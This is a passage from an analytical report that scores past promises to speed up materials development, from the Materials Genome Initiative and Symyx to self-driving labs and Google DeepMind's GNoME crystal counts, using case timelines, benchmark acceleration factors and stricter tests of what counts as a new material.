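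This is partly because the NSF funds basic research. The National Academies' *Designing Materials to Revolutionize and Engineer Our Future* (2023) covers mainly projects funded in 2012 and 2013, since later ones had had less time to make a difference. Its examples from those years come from highlights and reports that the research teams supplied. The National Academies committee recommended closer work with industry and extra money for projects close to practical use. Both recommendations suggest that, ten years on, the link between discovery and deployment was still weak.

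### Where the approach worked

Lisa Friedersdorf of the White House science office and James Warren of NIST both have a stake in the MGI, but they are candid about its limits. Their review of its first decade and more, *Accelerating Materials Innovation* (2025), found that the approach had done best where the theory was mature and engineers already had software to apply it. Metals are the main example, because companies have been using and improving CALPHAD for 50 years. It also helped if the new material was close in composition to a familiar one. Repeated rounds of modelling and testing then usually led to a good recipe without much trouble.

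The work became much harder for less familiar materials. Polymers often lack models that an engineer can use straight away. Their molecules are long chains, and the National Research Council's committee warned in 2008 of a wide gap between the few atoms a computer can simulate and the behaviour of a solid piece of plastic. Suppliers also sell many proprietary variants of each plastic. Even for metals, CALPHAD databases cover only some of the possible alloys. Friedersdorf and Warren call the need for experiments to fill these gaps "the critical bottleneck" for ICME. Ford and Pratt & Whitney had found much the same two decades earlier.

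Machine learning has, however, had at least one success with polymers. An NSF-funded team trained a model on gas measurements from about 750 polymers and used it to predict the behaviour of about 11,000 more. The team made two of the most promising, and both separated carbon dioxide from methane better than the previous upper limit. Plentiful data made up for the missing theory. But these were laboratory membranes, and the hard part of the promise is the development that follows.

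GE's experience supports the same conclusion. In *Materials for a Non-Steady-State World* (2016), Robert Schafrik, GE's former head of aviation materials, divided development projects into four kinds, gave the usual timeline for each, and judged whether it could be halved.

| Kind of project | Usual time | Could it take half as long? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing an existing material for a non-critical part | 2 to 5 years | Yes, at fairly low risk |
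| Changing an existing material for a critical part | 4 to 6 years | Yes, at fairly low risk |
| Putting a new material into a critical part | 10 to 12 years | Yes, at somewhat higher risk |
| Introducing a new class of material or process | Up to 20 years or more | Hard without costly parallel work |

Titanium aluminides belong in the last row. These compounds of titanium and aluminium weigh half as much as the nickel alloys they replace but crack more easily. GE began studying them in the 1980s and obtained a patent on a suitable recipe in 1990, but the first aircraft with titanium aluminide blades did not enter commercial service until 2011. Engineers had to work out new design rules, and suppliers had to increase production from a few thousand kilograms of metal a year to 450,000.

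The projects that were already short are thus the easiest to halve. Suppose a country ran one project of each kind, taking 3.5, 5, 11 and 20 years, and halved the first three. The total would fall from 39.5 years to just under 30, a cut of about 25%. A programme could therefore halve the time for most of its projects without halving the total.

### Ferrium M54 in detail

M54, the Navy's hook-shank steel, is the best-documented success. NIST recorded what helped and hindered the project at each stage.

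| Stage | Months, by NIST's count | What sped it up | What slowed it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | About 8 | QuesTek's own databases and models | No major delay recorded |
| Development | About 28 | In-house melting; models of scale-up; production of M54 for another customer | Waiting for grants and for time at an outside melting firm |
| Manufacturing | 54 | Early prediction of handbook values; partners' experience with similar parts | Finding funds; gathering handbook data; machining problems |
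| Deployment | About 16 | A QuesTek metallurgist at the forge | Coordinating the finishing firms |

The month counts don't all match NIST's dates. January to October 2007 is nine or ten months, not eight, and January 2010 to April 2014 is 52 months, not 54. Design and development also overlapped by up to two months, and no stage covers the summer of 2014. The errors are small, and the total of nine years is sound.

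Waiting for funding repeatedly delayed the work. The Navy paid for it through a federal scheme for small businesses, which releases funds in phases, and QuesTek had to report, apply and wait before each new phase. The scheme's advantage was that it let the Navy buy from QuesTek without holding a competition. Queues also caused delays, because the contractor that melted the 1,500-pound batch had to fit it around its regular orders, and the larger firms later did the same.

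Experience helped with two manufacturing steps, forging and heat treatment, and both went fairly smoothly. SIFCO, the forging company, had already forged hook shanks, as well as a similar steel called Ferrium S53. It combined this knowledge with laboratory measurements of how M54 deforms under pressure, and used a computer model to adjust the forging process. Bodycote, which did the heat treatment, had already treated an M54 part for the oil and gas industry.

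Machining ran into problems. Some of the trial cuts had been on steel with a hardness of 40 on the Rockwell C scale, but the finished parts measured 54. The shanks' thin walls vibrated under the cutter, and the tool supplier had never worked with M54. The parts then had to go through several more firms for surface treatment, bearings and cadmium plating, but they were still ready before the promised date of March 2016.

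NIST concluded that the two main obstacles, funding and access to other companies' equipment, were essentially non-technical. Better software would have done little about either, though dedicated equipment for medium-sized batches would have helped with the access problem.

The MGI's goal was to halve development time, but NIST presents M54, which took nine years, as meeting an MGI goal of a new material in less than ten years. Schafrik gives 10 to 12 years as the usual time for a new material in a critical part, which makes the speedup 1.1 to 1.3. M54 would count as a halving only against a baseline of 18 years or more.

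The MGI also deserves little credit for the design, because QuesTek settled on the composition in 2007, four years before the initiative began, using private databases. M54 is evidence for ICME, which QuesTek had practised for years, rather than for the federal programme that later adopted the approach. NIST calls the project a current baseline for critical aerospace parts. If so, the next such steel would have to take four and a half years to show that development time had halved.

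### Other materials that arrived early

GE has the best claim to having actually halved development time. The table compares its alloys with M54. The usual development times come from Schafrik, except in the second row, where both numbers come from NIST.

| Material | Time taken | Usual time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrium M54 steel | 9 years | 10 to 12 years | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| GE jet-engine alloys, unnamed | 9 years | 15 years | 1.7 |
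| René N515, a turbine-blade alloy | 2 years | 4 to 6 years | 2 to 3 |
| René 65, a turbine-disk alloy | 4 years | 10 to 12 years | 2.5 to 3 |

The figure of nine years instead of 15 comes from NIST's *Data Driven*, a web page that neither names the alloys nor gives a source. The alloys are evidently not René N515 or René 65, which took much less time. The same page credits data and modelling with getting the metals in Apple's watches ready for market in about two years, but gives no baseline. Friedersdorf and Warren mention an alloy that the US Mint uses in coins, and say only that developing it took a fraction of the traditional time.

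The development of the alloy René N515 is better documented. In the mid-2000s, GE noticed that its blades were using up the world's supply of rhenium, a rare metal whose price rose fivefold. It wanted an alloy with half as much rhenium that would fit existing engines without a redesign. GE's models drew on 25 years of data from thousands of blade-alloy tests. For three months, engineers compared the predictions with test castings and found reasonable agreement. After three more months of modelling, they decided to skip the usual medium-sized batches and order full-scale ones. The aviation regulator certified the alloy two years after the project began.

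For René 65, GE wanted a disk alloy that did not need special presses, because it expected a shortage of them. It again went straight to full scale, then involved ten forging suppliers and made 250 forgings. The tests took a million hours, the equivalent of nearly 30 machines running day and night for all four years. GE saved time partly by paying to have more work done at once.

Schafrik argues that the fast projects stood out because their tasks overlapped, not because each task went faster, and that even perfect computer models would not guarantee earlier use. He may slightly understate the models' contribution. Overlapping tasks is risky because a mistake in the recipe would waste all the work that follows, and the models gave GE the confidence to take that risk. But the company also needed an urgent reason, a large budget and design engineers who helped lead the project from the start.

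Other materials that reached the market quickly also had customers waiting, and some were developed without modern computing. Neodymium magnets took two years in the 1980s, when cobalt for the existing magnets was hard to obtain. A group of aluminium-cerium casting alloys took about three years from conception in 2014. Apple introduced a stiffer aluminium alloy in 2015, a year after customers found they could bend the previous iPhone by hand, although nobody outside the company knows when the work began. A lead-free solder took longer, from 1994 to 2006, but became a worldwide standard once regulators restricted lead. A new material evidently reaches the market faster when an existing product needs it, with or without better tools.

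### What a list of successes can prove

The GE alloys prove that a halving is possible. They are better evidence than most, because Schafrik compares them with similar alloys from the same industry. But we can't tell from them how often it happens, since nobody has listed the projects that used the same tools but failed or took the usual time. GE had tried and failed three times in 20 years to make a disk alloy of the René 65 type, and the four years cover only the attempt that worked.

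Natural variation makes selected cases look even better. About a third of the cases in Musso's survey of plastics took one to three years, compared with an average of 8.5 years. Anyone who reported only cases from that third could claim a speedup of at least 2.8 times without using any new tool.

A fairer test would choose the cases before anyone knew how they turned out. For example, researchers could take every alloy that enters the aerospace handbook, find when it was first proposed, and see whether the time from proposal to entry has shrunk since 2000. This would still leave out failures, but it would include slow successes as well as famous ones. It would also provide the baseline that the MGI lacked.

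The programme's supporters can fairly reply that speed was never its only purpose. Friedersdorf and Warren think its main effect on the field was closer cooperation between modellers and experimenters. Researchers used to pass on their results and hope that someone would use them, but joint teams are now considered best practice. The field also has large public databases, which were once rare. Progress on data sharing is uneven, though, because universities and companies still offer little reward for it.

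The budget was also modest. The Human Genome Project, which inspired the MGI's name, cost $3 billion over 13 years and dealt with one kind of data. The MGI had about a third of that to cover every kind of material. NSF grants in the 2021 round were worth $1.2 million to $1.8 million each, while the 2008 committee had suggested at least $10 million for a major engineering problem. A critic could answer that the government knew its budget when it promised to halve development time, and that databases and trained students are only means to that goal. Both points are reasonable, but the supporters' defence is about whether the money was well spent, and a forecaster needs to know whether development sped up as much as promised.

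On that question, the fairest score for both AIM and the MGI is "not shown" rather than "failed". A forecaster who needs a number could use the companies' reports of 15 to 25% less time as a rough guide to typical gains, and GE's two- to threefold speedup as a guide for familiar metals with plentiful data and an urgent buyer. Even Schafrik, who knew the GE projects well, was more optimistic than this at a forum recorded in the National Academies' *The Past Half Century of Engineering* (2015), where he predicted that materials of every kind would eventually take a third of the time to develop. A year later, he wrote that even a halving would be difficult for a new class of material.

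## Scoring the promises of tenfold and greater speed

The other four promises in the reference class went well beyond a halving, from BIG-MAP's factor of at least 5 to Symyx's 100 or more. JCESR, a US battery programme, falls outside the class because it promised a better battery rather than a faster search. It is still worth scoring beside them because it had a numerical target and a deadline, which most of the others lacked.

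### Symyx and the hundredfold claim

In the 1980s and 1990s, drug researchers began making and testing compounds in large batches, a method called combinatorial chemistry. Peter Schultz, a chemist at Berkeley, thought it would also work for plastics, catalysts and superconductors. To persuade the drug entrepreneur Alejandro Zaffaroni, he and a physicist made 128 compounds on a one-inch chip. Schultz and Zaffaroni founded Symyx in 1994 with $1 million, according to a company history, *Symyx Technologies, Inc.*

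The argument for working this way was based on the number of possible recipes. *The emergence and diffusion of DNA microarray technology*, a 2006 history of a related method, quotes a calculation by Henry Weinberg, Symyx's chief technical officer, and James Engstrom of Cornell. There are 2,300 ways to pick three elements from a list of 25. If the proportions vary in steps of 5%, each trio allows 231 recipes, for a total of 399,025 after removing duplicates. Symyx estimated that a chemist and a technician using traditional methods could make and test 500 to 1,000 materials a year, so they would need 400 to 800 years to try every recipe.

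Symyx Technologies claimed to be 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than traditional research, but later gave investors smaller figures. Its *Form 10-K* for 2008, the annual report that US law requires of listed companies, said the same two people could do 10 to 25 times more experiments a year in its laboratories, at 90% lower cost per experiment. Both claims could be true if some steps became 100 times faster and others did not. The lower speed figure is a better guide to what a customer got, but it is only a task speedup. Even at that rate, two people would need 16 to 80 years to get through the 399,025 recipes.

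Testing materials was harder to speed up than making them. In 1998 Luke Schneider, who ran similar work at the research institute SRI International, asked MIT Technology Review, "How do you measure the strength of a nanogram of material?" Symyx found quick tests for some properties. For example, an infrared camera above the tray could show which mixtures were giving off heat and therefore reacting. This test suits catalysts, substances that speed up chemical reactions, and catalysts made up 7 of the 16 discoveries Symyx had licensed by 2006.

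High-throughput experiments are less suited to some other materials. A solar cell's performance depends heavily on how each layer is processed and on the interfaces between layers, so testing a tray of different compositions misses much of what determines it. Green, Choi and colleagues (2017) raised this problem in *Fulfilling the promise of the materials genome initiative with high-throughput experimental methodologies*, even though they championed the method and thought it could bring materials to market at unprecedented speed.

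By about 2005, three of Symyx's materials were on the market and another dozen technologies were in development. The three were a catalyst used by Dow, a phosphor used by the imaging company Agfa, and a polymer for electronics used by JSR of Tokyo. The Dow catalyst is the easiest to time. Dow Chemical and Symyx Technologies' *Collaborative Research and License Agreement* (1999) took effect on 1 January 1999. Dow launched VERSIFY, the plastics it makes with the catalyst, in early 2004, according to Adhesives & Sealants Industry's *Dow and Symyx Technologies Commence Alliance Agreement*. That is five years from contract to product, two to four times as fast as the usual 10 to 20 years. The true speedup was probably smaller, because an ordinary plastic needs much less qualification than an aircraft steel and would have taken less time anyway.

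In 2003 ExxonMobil signed a five-year agreement with Symyx worth $200 million, and Dow followed with one worth $120 million. In 2007 Isy Goldwasser, who had been with Symyx since its founding, told AUTM (2007), an association for university technology licensing, that the company had achieved its vision of making research "faster, better and more efficient". But ExxonMobil's agreement expired in 2008, and its payments to Symyx fell from $51 million in 2006 to $14 million in 2009. Symyx cut about 15% of its staff in late 2008 and began cutting another 15% a year later.

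Symyx Technologies' *Form 10-K* for 2009 reports that in February 2010 Symyx agreed to transfer its laboratory business to a new company led by the unit's president. Symyx would receive a $10 million note and a stake of about 19.5% in the new company, but would also contribute about $8.6 million of working capital, mostly cash. Symyx kept its software business and its royalties, and expected "no further materials development".

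The failure of Symyx's business does not prove that its method failed. The recession hurt research budgets, though ExxonMobil's agreement had run out in May 2008, before the worst of it. Symyx also sold its machines to its customers and named their in-house laboratories as its main competitor in research, so its success may have reduced demand for its services. Other companies used the same approach. BASF's *Pioneering thinker* credits the German firm hte with finding catalysts up to 100 times faster than a few years before, the same factor that Symyx advertised.

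The chemist Geoffrey Ozin was gloomier in Advanced Science News' *What ever happened to combinatorial materials discovery?* (2020), writing that the field seemed to fade after about a decade of excitement and that it was unclear whether it had led to new products. He was too harsh on the second point, since Dow, Agfa and JSR all used Symyx's materials. A fair assessment is that Symyx reached a tenth to a quarter of the advertised speed in the laboratory, and that the speedup for the one product with clear dates was at best 2 to 4 times.

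### Five times the energy at a fifth of the cost

The US Department of Energy set up the Joint Center for Energy Storage Research (JCESR) in late 2012. Argonne National Laboratory led it, with more than 150 scientists from national laboratories, universities and companies. According to JCESR (2019), the aim was to store five times as much energy for a given size or weight as the commercial lithium-ion batteries of 2012, at a fifth of the cost, within five years.

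This goal implies a speedup, although JCESR did not state one. If energy density would otherwise have risen by 5% a year, a fivefold increase would have taken 33 years. Achieving it in five would therefore be a nearly sevenfold speedup, and the battery also had to be much cheaper.

The wording softened as the deadline approached. Argonne National Laboratory's *JCESR accomplishments halfway through its five-year charter* describes the aim as two prototypes, one for vehicles and one for the electricity grid, with "the potential" to meet both targets "when scaled to manufacturing". By the end of the five years, JCESR described prototypes that "significantly reduce" cost and increase energy density, without saying by how much. On the original wording, the programme missed, because no battery on sale at the end of 2017 came close to both targets, but someone who scored only the last version could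 call it a success.

The programme still did useful science. Its researchers published 380 papers and formed three start-ups. They showed that magnesium ions, which carry twice the charge of lithium ions, can move quickly through a solid. They also found that a short-lived form of the ion breaks down the liquid it travels through, which is a major reason magnesium batteries fail. After a panel of outside reviewers examined the first five years, the department renewed JCESR, with $24 million for 2018, according to NS Energy. JCESR closed at the end of 2023.

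JCESR's director, George Crabtree, called the targets "stretch goals", which managers often set without expecting to reach them. Slides by Crabtree (2022) describe an ambitious original vision, in which a single cheap battery would serve both cars and the grid and JCESR would not work on improving lithium-ion. The ambition of the targets is a reasonable defence of the programme's managers, but it does not change the score.

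### Materials acceleration platforms

In 2018, Mission Innovation promised a tenfold speedup, which is closer to what people now forecast for AI. Even if its robotic laboratories took five years to build, the first materials should have reached the market by about 2025.

Institutions are still opening the laboratories. In 2026 the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany introduced an Energy Materials Acceleration Platform, which will investigate thousands of variants of materials for thin-film solar cells, according to *Automated Lab Speeds Up Material Development*. The tenfold claim therefore remains unproven, though a late start is not a failure and Mission Innovation set no deadline.

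Industry has not settled the question either. In *Accelerating energy materials discovery in practice*, a talk on her work at the Toyota Research Institute, Hung said it was often unclear whether data science, AI and automation help companies develop materials faster. Toyota has much to gain from better battery materials and has invested in these tools, so her doubts carry some weight. The best score for Mission Innovation is "not shown", the same as for the MGI. The European project BIG-MAP has until 2030, and the Toronto consortium set no date. All three promises rely on automated laboratories, so the speed of those laboratories is the most direct evidence so far.

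### How self-driving labs measure speed

In a self-driving lab, an algorithm chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the algorithm uses the result to choose the next one. Most use Bayesian optimization. The program fits a statistical model to the results so far, and the model predicts the outcome of every possible experiment and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The program then picks an experiment that is likely to go well or that would reveal a lot about an unexplored region.

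Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, set out two ways to compare such an algorithm with a reference method. The acceleration factor measures how much sooner the algorithm reaches a chosen target:

acceleration factor = *n*(reference) ÷ *n*(algorithm)

Here *n* is the number of experiments each method needs to reach the target. The enhancement factor measures how much better the algorithm's best result is after the same number of experiments:

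enhancement factor = *y*(algorithm) ÷ *y*(reference)

where *y* is the best result found so far. Suppose a laboratory is looking for a strong glue. If the algorithm reaches the target strength after 10 tests and the reference method after 60, the acceleration factor is 6. If the algorithm's best glue after 10 tests is 25% stronger than the reference method's best, the enhancement factor is 1.25.

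The most common reference method is random sampling, which picks each experiment by chance. One advantage is that simple probability predicts how well it will do. Let *F*(*y*) be the chance that one random experiment gives a result of *y* or worse. The experiments are independent, so the chance that two in a row do no better than *y* is *F*(*y*) × *F*(*y*), and the chance that all *n* do no better is *F*(*y*)ⁿ. This is also the chance that the best of the *n* results is no better than *y*. The typical best result is the one that the search is as likely to beat as to miss, so this chance must equal one half:

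1/2 = *F*(*y*)ⁿ

Adesiji and colleagues call this the expected best result, though strictly it is the median. With a single experiment, it is the median of all possible results, and as *n* grows, it approaches the best of them.

The formula also gives the number of random experiments needed for an even chance of reaching a target. For a target in the top 10% of all possibilities, *F*(*y*) is 0.9 and the number is about 7. The top 1% takes 69 experiments and the top 0.1% takes 693. An algorithm that needed 12 experiments to reach the top 1% would have an acceleration factor of nearly 6, but if it needed 24 to reach the top 0.1%, its factor for that target would be 29. The choice of target can therefore affect the acceleration factor more than the choice of algorithm does.

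The enhancement factor depends on the material being studied, because it cannot exceed the best possible result divided by the median one, a ratio Adesiji and colleagues call the contrast. If the strongest possible glue is only 20% stronger than the median glue, even a perfect algorithm cannot score above 1.2. During a search, the factor usually peaks after 10 to 20 experiments for each variable the laboratory can adjust, then falls as random sampling catches up.

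### What the benchmarks found

Adesiji and colleagues found 111 studies of self-driving labs, but only about 40% directly measured performance against another method. The review draws on 63 benchmarks from 42 studies, and the most common comparison was with random sampling. Acceleration factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. The table gives some examples.

| What the laboratory wanted | Reference method | Acceleration factor | Source of the results |
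|---|---|---|---|
| Conductive palladium films | Random sampling | 100 | Past experiments, used in a simulation |
| Tough structures, target set by the algorithm's best result | Evenly spaced grid | 56 | New experiments |
| Tough structures, target set by the grid's best result | Evenly spaced grid | 18 | New experiments |
| Conductive battery electrolytes | Random sampling | 6 | Past experiments |
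| The best temperature for making a material | Human experts | 1.3 | Computer model |

The second and third rows come from the same study, by Gongora and colleagues, so changing the target tripled the factor. The reference method in that study tested 600 designs three times each, but someone who could look at the results along the way would probably have stopped sooner.

Most of the benchmarks are retrospective. Researchers take a table of finished experiments, hide the results, and count how many the algorithm has to uncover before it finds a good one. These tests are easy to run and repeat, but the algorithm can choose only from experiments that someone has already done, and the tests leave out equipment failures and spoiled samples. The review lists 33 acceleration factors and classes only seven as experimental.

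Those seven have a median of 18, though, which is higher than the median for the whole list, so there is no sign that the algorithms work only in simulations. Wu and colleagues, for example, used an algorithm to make gold nanoparticles with particular optical properties. It met all four of their objectives, while random sampling failed to meet the last one in 30 attempts. But seven cases are too few to support a firm average, and the 60% of studies without a benchmark might have shown smaller gains if they had included one.

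The gains may also be larger on harder problems. The acceleration factor tended to rise with the number of variables, because random sampling becomes less effective as the space of possibilities grows, while the algorithm can learn which regions to ignore. A commercial material can have dozens of variables, counting every ingredient and processing step. But measurement errors work against these gains. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, adding noise sharply increased the number of experiments the algorithm needed on the most complex problems.

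Computer-only searches can be faster still. In *By how much can closed-loop frameworks accelerate computational materials discovery?*, Kavalsky, Hegde and colleagues (2023) timed a search for catalysts that used quantum-mechanical DFT calculations. They estimated that automation, faster calculations and better choice of candidates made the search about 10 times faster. Replacing some of the DFT with machine learning raised the estimate to 15–20 times.

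Their timings show how a very large task speedup can have a small effect. Software took one second to identify the places where a molecule could attach to a surface, compared with ten minutes by hand. That is about 600 times faster, which they round to 1,000. But all the manual preparation and data handling for one catalyst took only 49 minutes, while the two main DFT calculations took 67 hours. Better settings and starting guesses cut the calculations to 38.5 hours. Automation also removed a delay of about nine hours, which occurred because researchers were asleep or busy when a calculation stopped.

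These add up to about 77 hours before and 38.5 after, only a twofold speedup per catalyst, so most of the tenfold gain must have come from calculating fewer catalysts. This is a useful speedup for part of the design stage. The work required no robots or chemicals, and it ended with a promising candidate that nobody has yet made.

### Random sampling and skilled chemists

An acceleration factor of 6 over random sampling does not mean that the laboratory is six times faster than its rivals, because no company develops materials by random sampling. A chemist who knows that a solvent always ruins the reaction will not test it in 20 different mixtures, as random sampling might. A comparison with experts would be ideal, but it is expensive and the result depends on which experts take part. Only two of the 33 acceleration factors in the review involve people.

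In the temperature search by Nakayama and colleagues, experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature and the algorithm needed 10, a speedup of about 1.3 times. Experts are hard to beat at this task because people can easily plot results against a single variable and see where the peak must be.

The other case, a study of battery electrolytes by Dave and colleagues, favours the algorithm. Random sampling did slightly better than a human, by a factor of 1.3, and the algorithm was 6 times faster than random sampling. If both comparisons used the same target, the algorithm was about 8 times faster than the human. Random sampling is therefore not always a weaker baseline than a human. People tend to keep testing recipes close to those they know, and sometimes the best recipe is quite different.

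In the most informative contest, 50 expert chemists and the algorithm tried to get the highest yield from the same reaction, which had ten variables. After five experiments, the chemists' yields were 15% higher than the algorithm's. By the 15th experiment the algorithm was ahead on average, and within 50 it had found the best possible conditions, which no chemist found. Expertise therefore helped most when there were few experiments. This weakens the case for using self-driving labs in the later stages of development, where a single test can cost as much as a 1,500-pound batch of steel.

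Since 2023, language models have become much better at chemistry, and laboratories now use AI agents that can read earlier research before choosing an experiment. Such an agent might have the chemists' head start and keep searching as long as the algorithm. The benchmarks may understate what the best current systems can do, because they mostly measure an older kind of algorithm that uses only the results it has been given.

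### From fewer experiments to fewer days

The acceleration factor compares numbers of experiments, so converting it to time saved requires knowing how long each experiment takes. Suppose a laboratory does one experiment a day, and 10 well-chosen experiments replace 60 random ones. The acceleration factor is 6, and the laboratory saves 50 days. If the whole project would have taken ten years, or about 3,650 days, it now takes about 3,600, an end-to-end speedup of 1.014.

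A project may need many such searches. Ten run in sequence would save 500 days and raise the end-to-end speedup to 1.16. Compared with experts who needed 13 experiments rather than 60, each search would save only three days, and ten would save a month.

The algorithm saves more time when experiments are slow. If each took a month, as tests of battery life can, it would save 50 months out of 120, for an end-to-end speedup of 1.7. Self-driving labs can probably help most with slow experiments, but the gains in battery testing have been modest so far. Thelen and colleagues tested algorithms on past data about battery life and found acceleration factors of 2 and 5.

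Laboratories can also save time by running experiments in parallel, which favours random sampling. Symyx's machines could have made all 60 random samples in one batch. If a batch took a day, random sampling would take one day, while an algorithm that needed ten experiments and waited for each result before choosing the next would take ten days. The algorithm's acceleration factor would still be 6. Having the algorithm choose several experiments at once reduces this problem, but it then has less information for each choice. Running fewer experiments always saves materials and money, but it saves time only when the laboratory cannot run them all together.

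### Working laboratories in 2026

The A-Lab in Berkeley, one of the best-known self-driving labs, makes and tests inorganic powders. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that it can run all night without people. Robots mix the ingredients, bake them and examine the products with X-rays, and an AI agent proposes what to try next. The lab now completes this cycle about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, the same factor that Symyx advertised around 2000.

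The robots still need human help when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. Work stops and a graduate student gets an alert, sometimes in bed. The student can log in, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem remotely. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could press its start button.

Better robots would help, but these stoppages alone cannot explain why a hundredfold faster cycle has not produced materials a hundred times sooner. If a jam stopped the laboratory from midnight until eight every morning, it would lose a third of its time, and its speed would fall from 100 times a human's to 67. Even if it were idle half the time, it would be 50 times as fast as a human.

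The A-Lab is more like a large team than a fast one. At 100 times human speed, it does as many experiments as 100 researchers working separately. A company that hired 100 extra researchers would expect more candidate materials, and probably better ones, but not that a ten-year project would finish in five weeks. Someone would still have to scale up the best candidate and persuade a customer to use it.

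The results also need checking. Adesiji and colleagues credit self-driving labs with discoveries in lasers, mechanical structures and battery materials, but these are laboratory results, not products on sale. The A-Lab had to correct a 2023 paper on its new materials after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the lab, remains confident and told Sisson, "I don't think people know what's about to hit them."

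## Checking counts of materials discovered with AI

Since 2023, the best-known evidence that AI speeds up materials discovery has been counts: 2.2 million crystals, 41 compounds in 17 days, 32 million battery materials searched in 80 hours. Dividing a count by the old rate of discovery turns it into a claim about speed. Google DeepMind did this when it announced the 2.2 million crystals, which it called "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge", according to 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*. That implies an old rate of about 2,750 crystals a year. If some of the crystals shouldn't be counted, the number of years falls too.

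Four questions, asked in this order, are enough to test most counts:

1. Is the material new, or is it a known one under another description?
2. Has anyone made it?
3. Is the sample what its makers say it is?
4. Is it useful?

Cheetham and Seshadri, chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, use a similar test in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024). They ask whether a predicted compound is novel, credible and useful, and they would not call it a "material" until it has shown some function. The third question is there because a robot, like a chemist, can misidentify what it has made.

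### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

The crystals came from GNoME (graph networks for materials exploration), described in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023). Software generated more than a billion candidates, largely by swapping elements in known crystals. A neural network predicted each candidate's energy and selected the promising ones. DFT calculations checked those, and the team added the results to the network's training data. Over six rounds, the share of selected candidates that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6% to over 80%.

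A crystal's calculated stability depends on which other compounds researchers compare it with. DeepMind's team first compared its candidates with compounds listed in 2021, and 2.2 million counted as stable. When the team added all of these to the list and compared them with one another too, only 381,000 still counted as stable. By DeepMind's own calculations, more than 1.8 million of the crystals in the headline figure should break down into other compounds. The remaining 381,000 are still about eight times the 48,000 stable crystals known before.

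To see how many of these were new, Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten at random from the 384,870 entries in the public database. For all ten, they found a known compound with essentially the same structure and similar elements. One entry, for example, gave hafnium and zirconium separate positions in the crystal. The two elements are so alike that they would almost certainly mix, making the material a close relative of a compound of zirconium, iridium and nitrogen that chemists reported in 1967. Ten entries is a small sample, but if fewer than 74% of the entries in the database had such a match, the chance of finding one for all ten would be less than 5%.

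DeepMind told 404 Media that it had reused known structures with different elements by design, and that it stood by all its claims. This is a reasonable defence of the method, because Cheetham and Seshadri themselves say that most breakthroughs come from exploring compounds chemists already know, and a longer list ought to help with that. It is a weaker defence of the count, because anyone can lengthen a list by swapping one element for a chemically similar one.

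Other entries are new but impractical or implausible. More than 18,000 contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, which are radioactive and extremely scarce. A ton of uranium ore yields less than a milligram of actinium. Another 23,500 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, told 404 Media that most high school students could see something wrong with another prediction, H₂O₁₁.

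The count in the table falls as the tests get stricter. The third and fourth rows each start from the stable list, not from the row above. The fourth uses an estimate of how many of the crystals would form with their atoms arranged as predicted.

| Test | Crystals that pass |
|---|---|
| More stable than the alternatives known in 2021 | 2.2 million |
| Still stable when compared with one another | 381,000 |
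| Free of the six radioactive elements | About 343,000 |
| Likely to form with the predicted arrangement of atoms | About 61,000 to 76,000 |
| Made by other researchers | 736 |

The 736 matches come from a database of crystals that experimenters have reported. They make up about one in 520 of the stable predictions. The share that can be made could be higher, since nobody has tried to make most of the others. The matches are good evidence that the predictions can be right, but not of a speedup, because chemists made these crystals without help from GNoME. At Google's implied rate of discovery, 736 crystals amount to about three months' worth of knowledge.

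DeepMind says GNoME's structures have since guided chemists in synthesizing several previously unknown caesium compounds that might be useful in electronics or energy storage, according to Nature's October 2025 feature *AI is dreaming up millions of new materials. Are they any good?* A forecaster should count these compounds rather than the 2.2 million structures GNoME predicted, even though there are far fewer of them.

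Merchant and colleagues list 528 crystals that might conduct lithium ions in batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri object that many contain elements such as tellurium or iodine, which let lithium move easily but tend to break down at battery voltages. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who helped lead the GNoME work and later co-founded Periodic Labs, told Nature that the tool was meant to point researchers towards compounds worth investigating, and that nobody can simulate a material and have it become "an incredible product".

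### Ordered on the computer, disordered in the furnace

The estimate in the fourth row concerns a technical fault that also affects the other projects. A DFT calculation requires a specific atom in each position, but in many real crystals, similar elements share a set of positions at random. In a salt crystal containing both sodium and potassium, for instance, either can occupy any of the metal positions. Chemists call this compositional disorder. A program that must assign every atom a definite position will produce an ordered version, which then enters the database as a separate and apparently new crystal.

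Heat favours disorder. A crystal tends towards the arrangement with the lowest free energy,

*G* = *E* − *TS*

where *E* is its energy, *T* the absolute temperature and *S* the entropy, which is higher when the atoms have more possible arrangements. If two elements share their positions half and half, completely random mixing adds *k* ln 2 of entropy per position, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. In a furnace at 1,000°C, this lowers the free energy by about 76 thousandths of an electronvolt per position. The ordered version therefore wins only if order saves more energy than that, and swapping two nearly identical elements changes the energy very little. GNoME's calculations apply at absolute zero, where *TS* vanishes and order can win by the smallest margin.

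Johannes Margraf of the University of Bayreuth and his colleagues trained a model on experimentally measured crystals to predict which compounds would be disordered. Nature reports that the model predicted disorder in 80 to 84% of the compounds on GNoME's stable list. This figure is also a machine-learning prediction, but the symmetry of the crystals supports it. Forcing similar atoms into separate places makes a crystal less symmetrical, and the four most common symmetry types in GNoME's list, which cover about 34% of it, all lack a centre of symmetry. Only one of the 24 most common types in the database of experimental crystals lacks one, and it covers about 1% of that database. Cubuk accepts that many of the predicted compounds will turn out to be disordered.

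A disordered crystal can still be useful, and people often add disorder on purpose to tune a material's properties. But its properties may differ from those predicted. Margraf told Nature that ignoring disorder produces both false positives and false negatives, since some useful properties exist only because of disorder.

### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

Berkeley's A-Lab went further than GNoME by making its compounds. Its paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, appeared alongside GNoME's in November 2023 and originally reported 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days. The robots did 21 experiments a day, according to Chemistry World (2024), which comes to about 357 over the 17 days.

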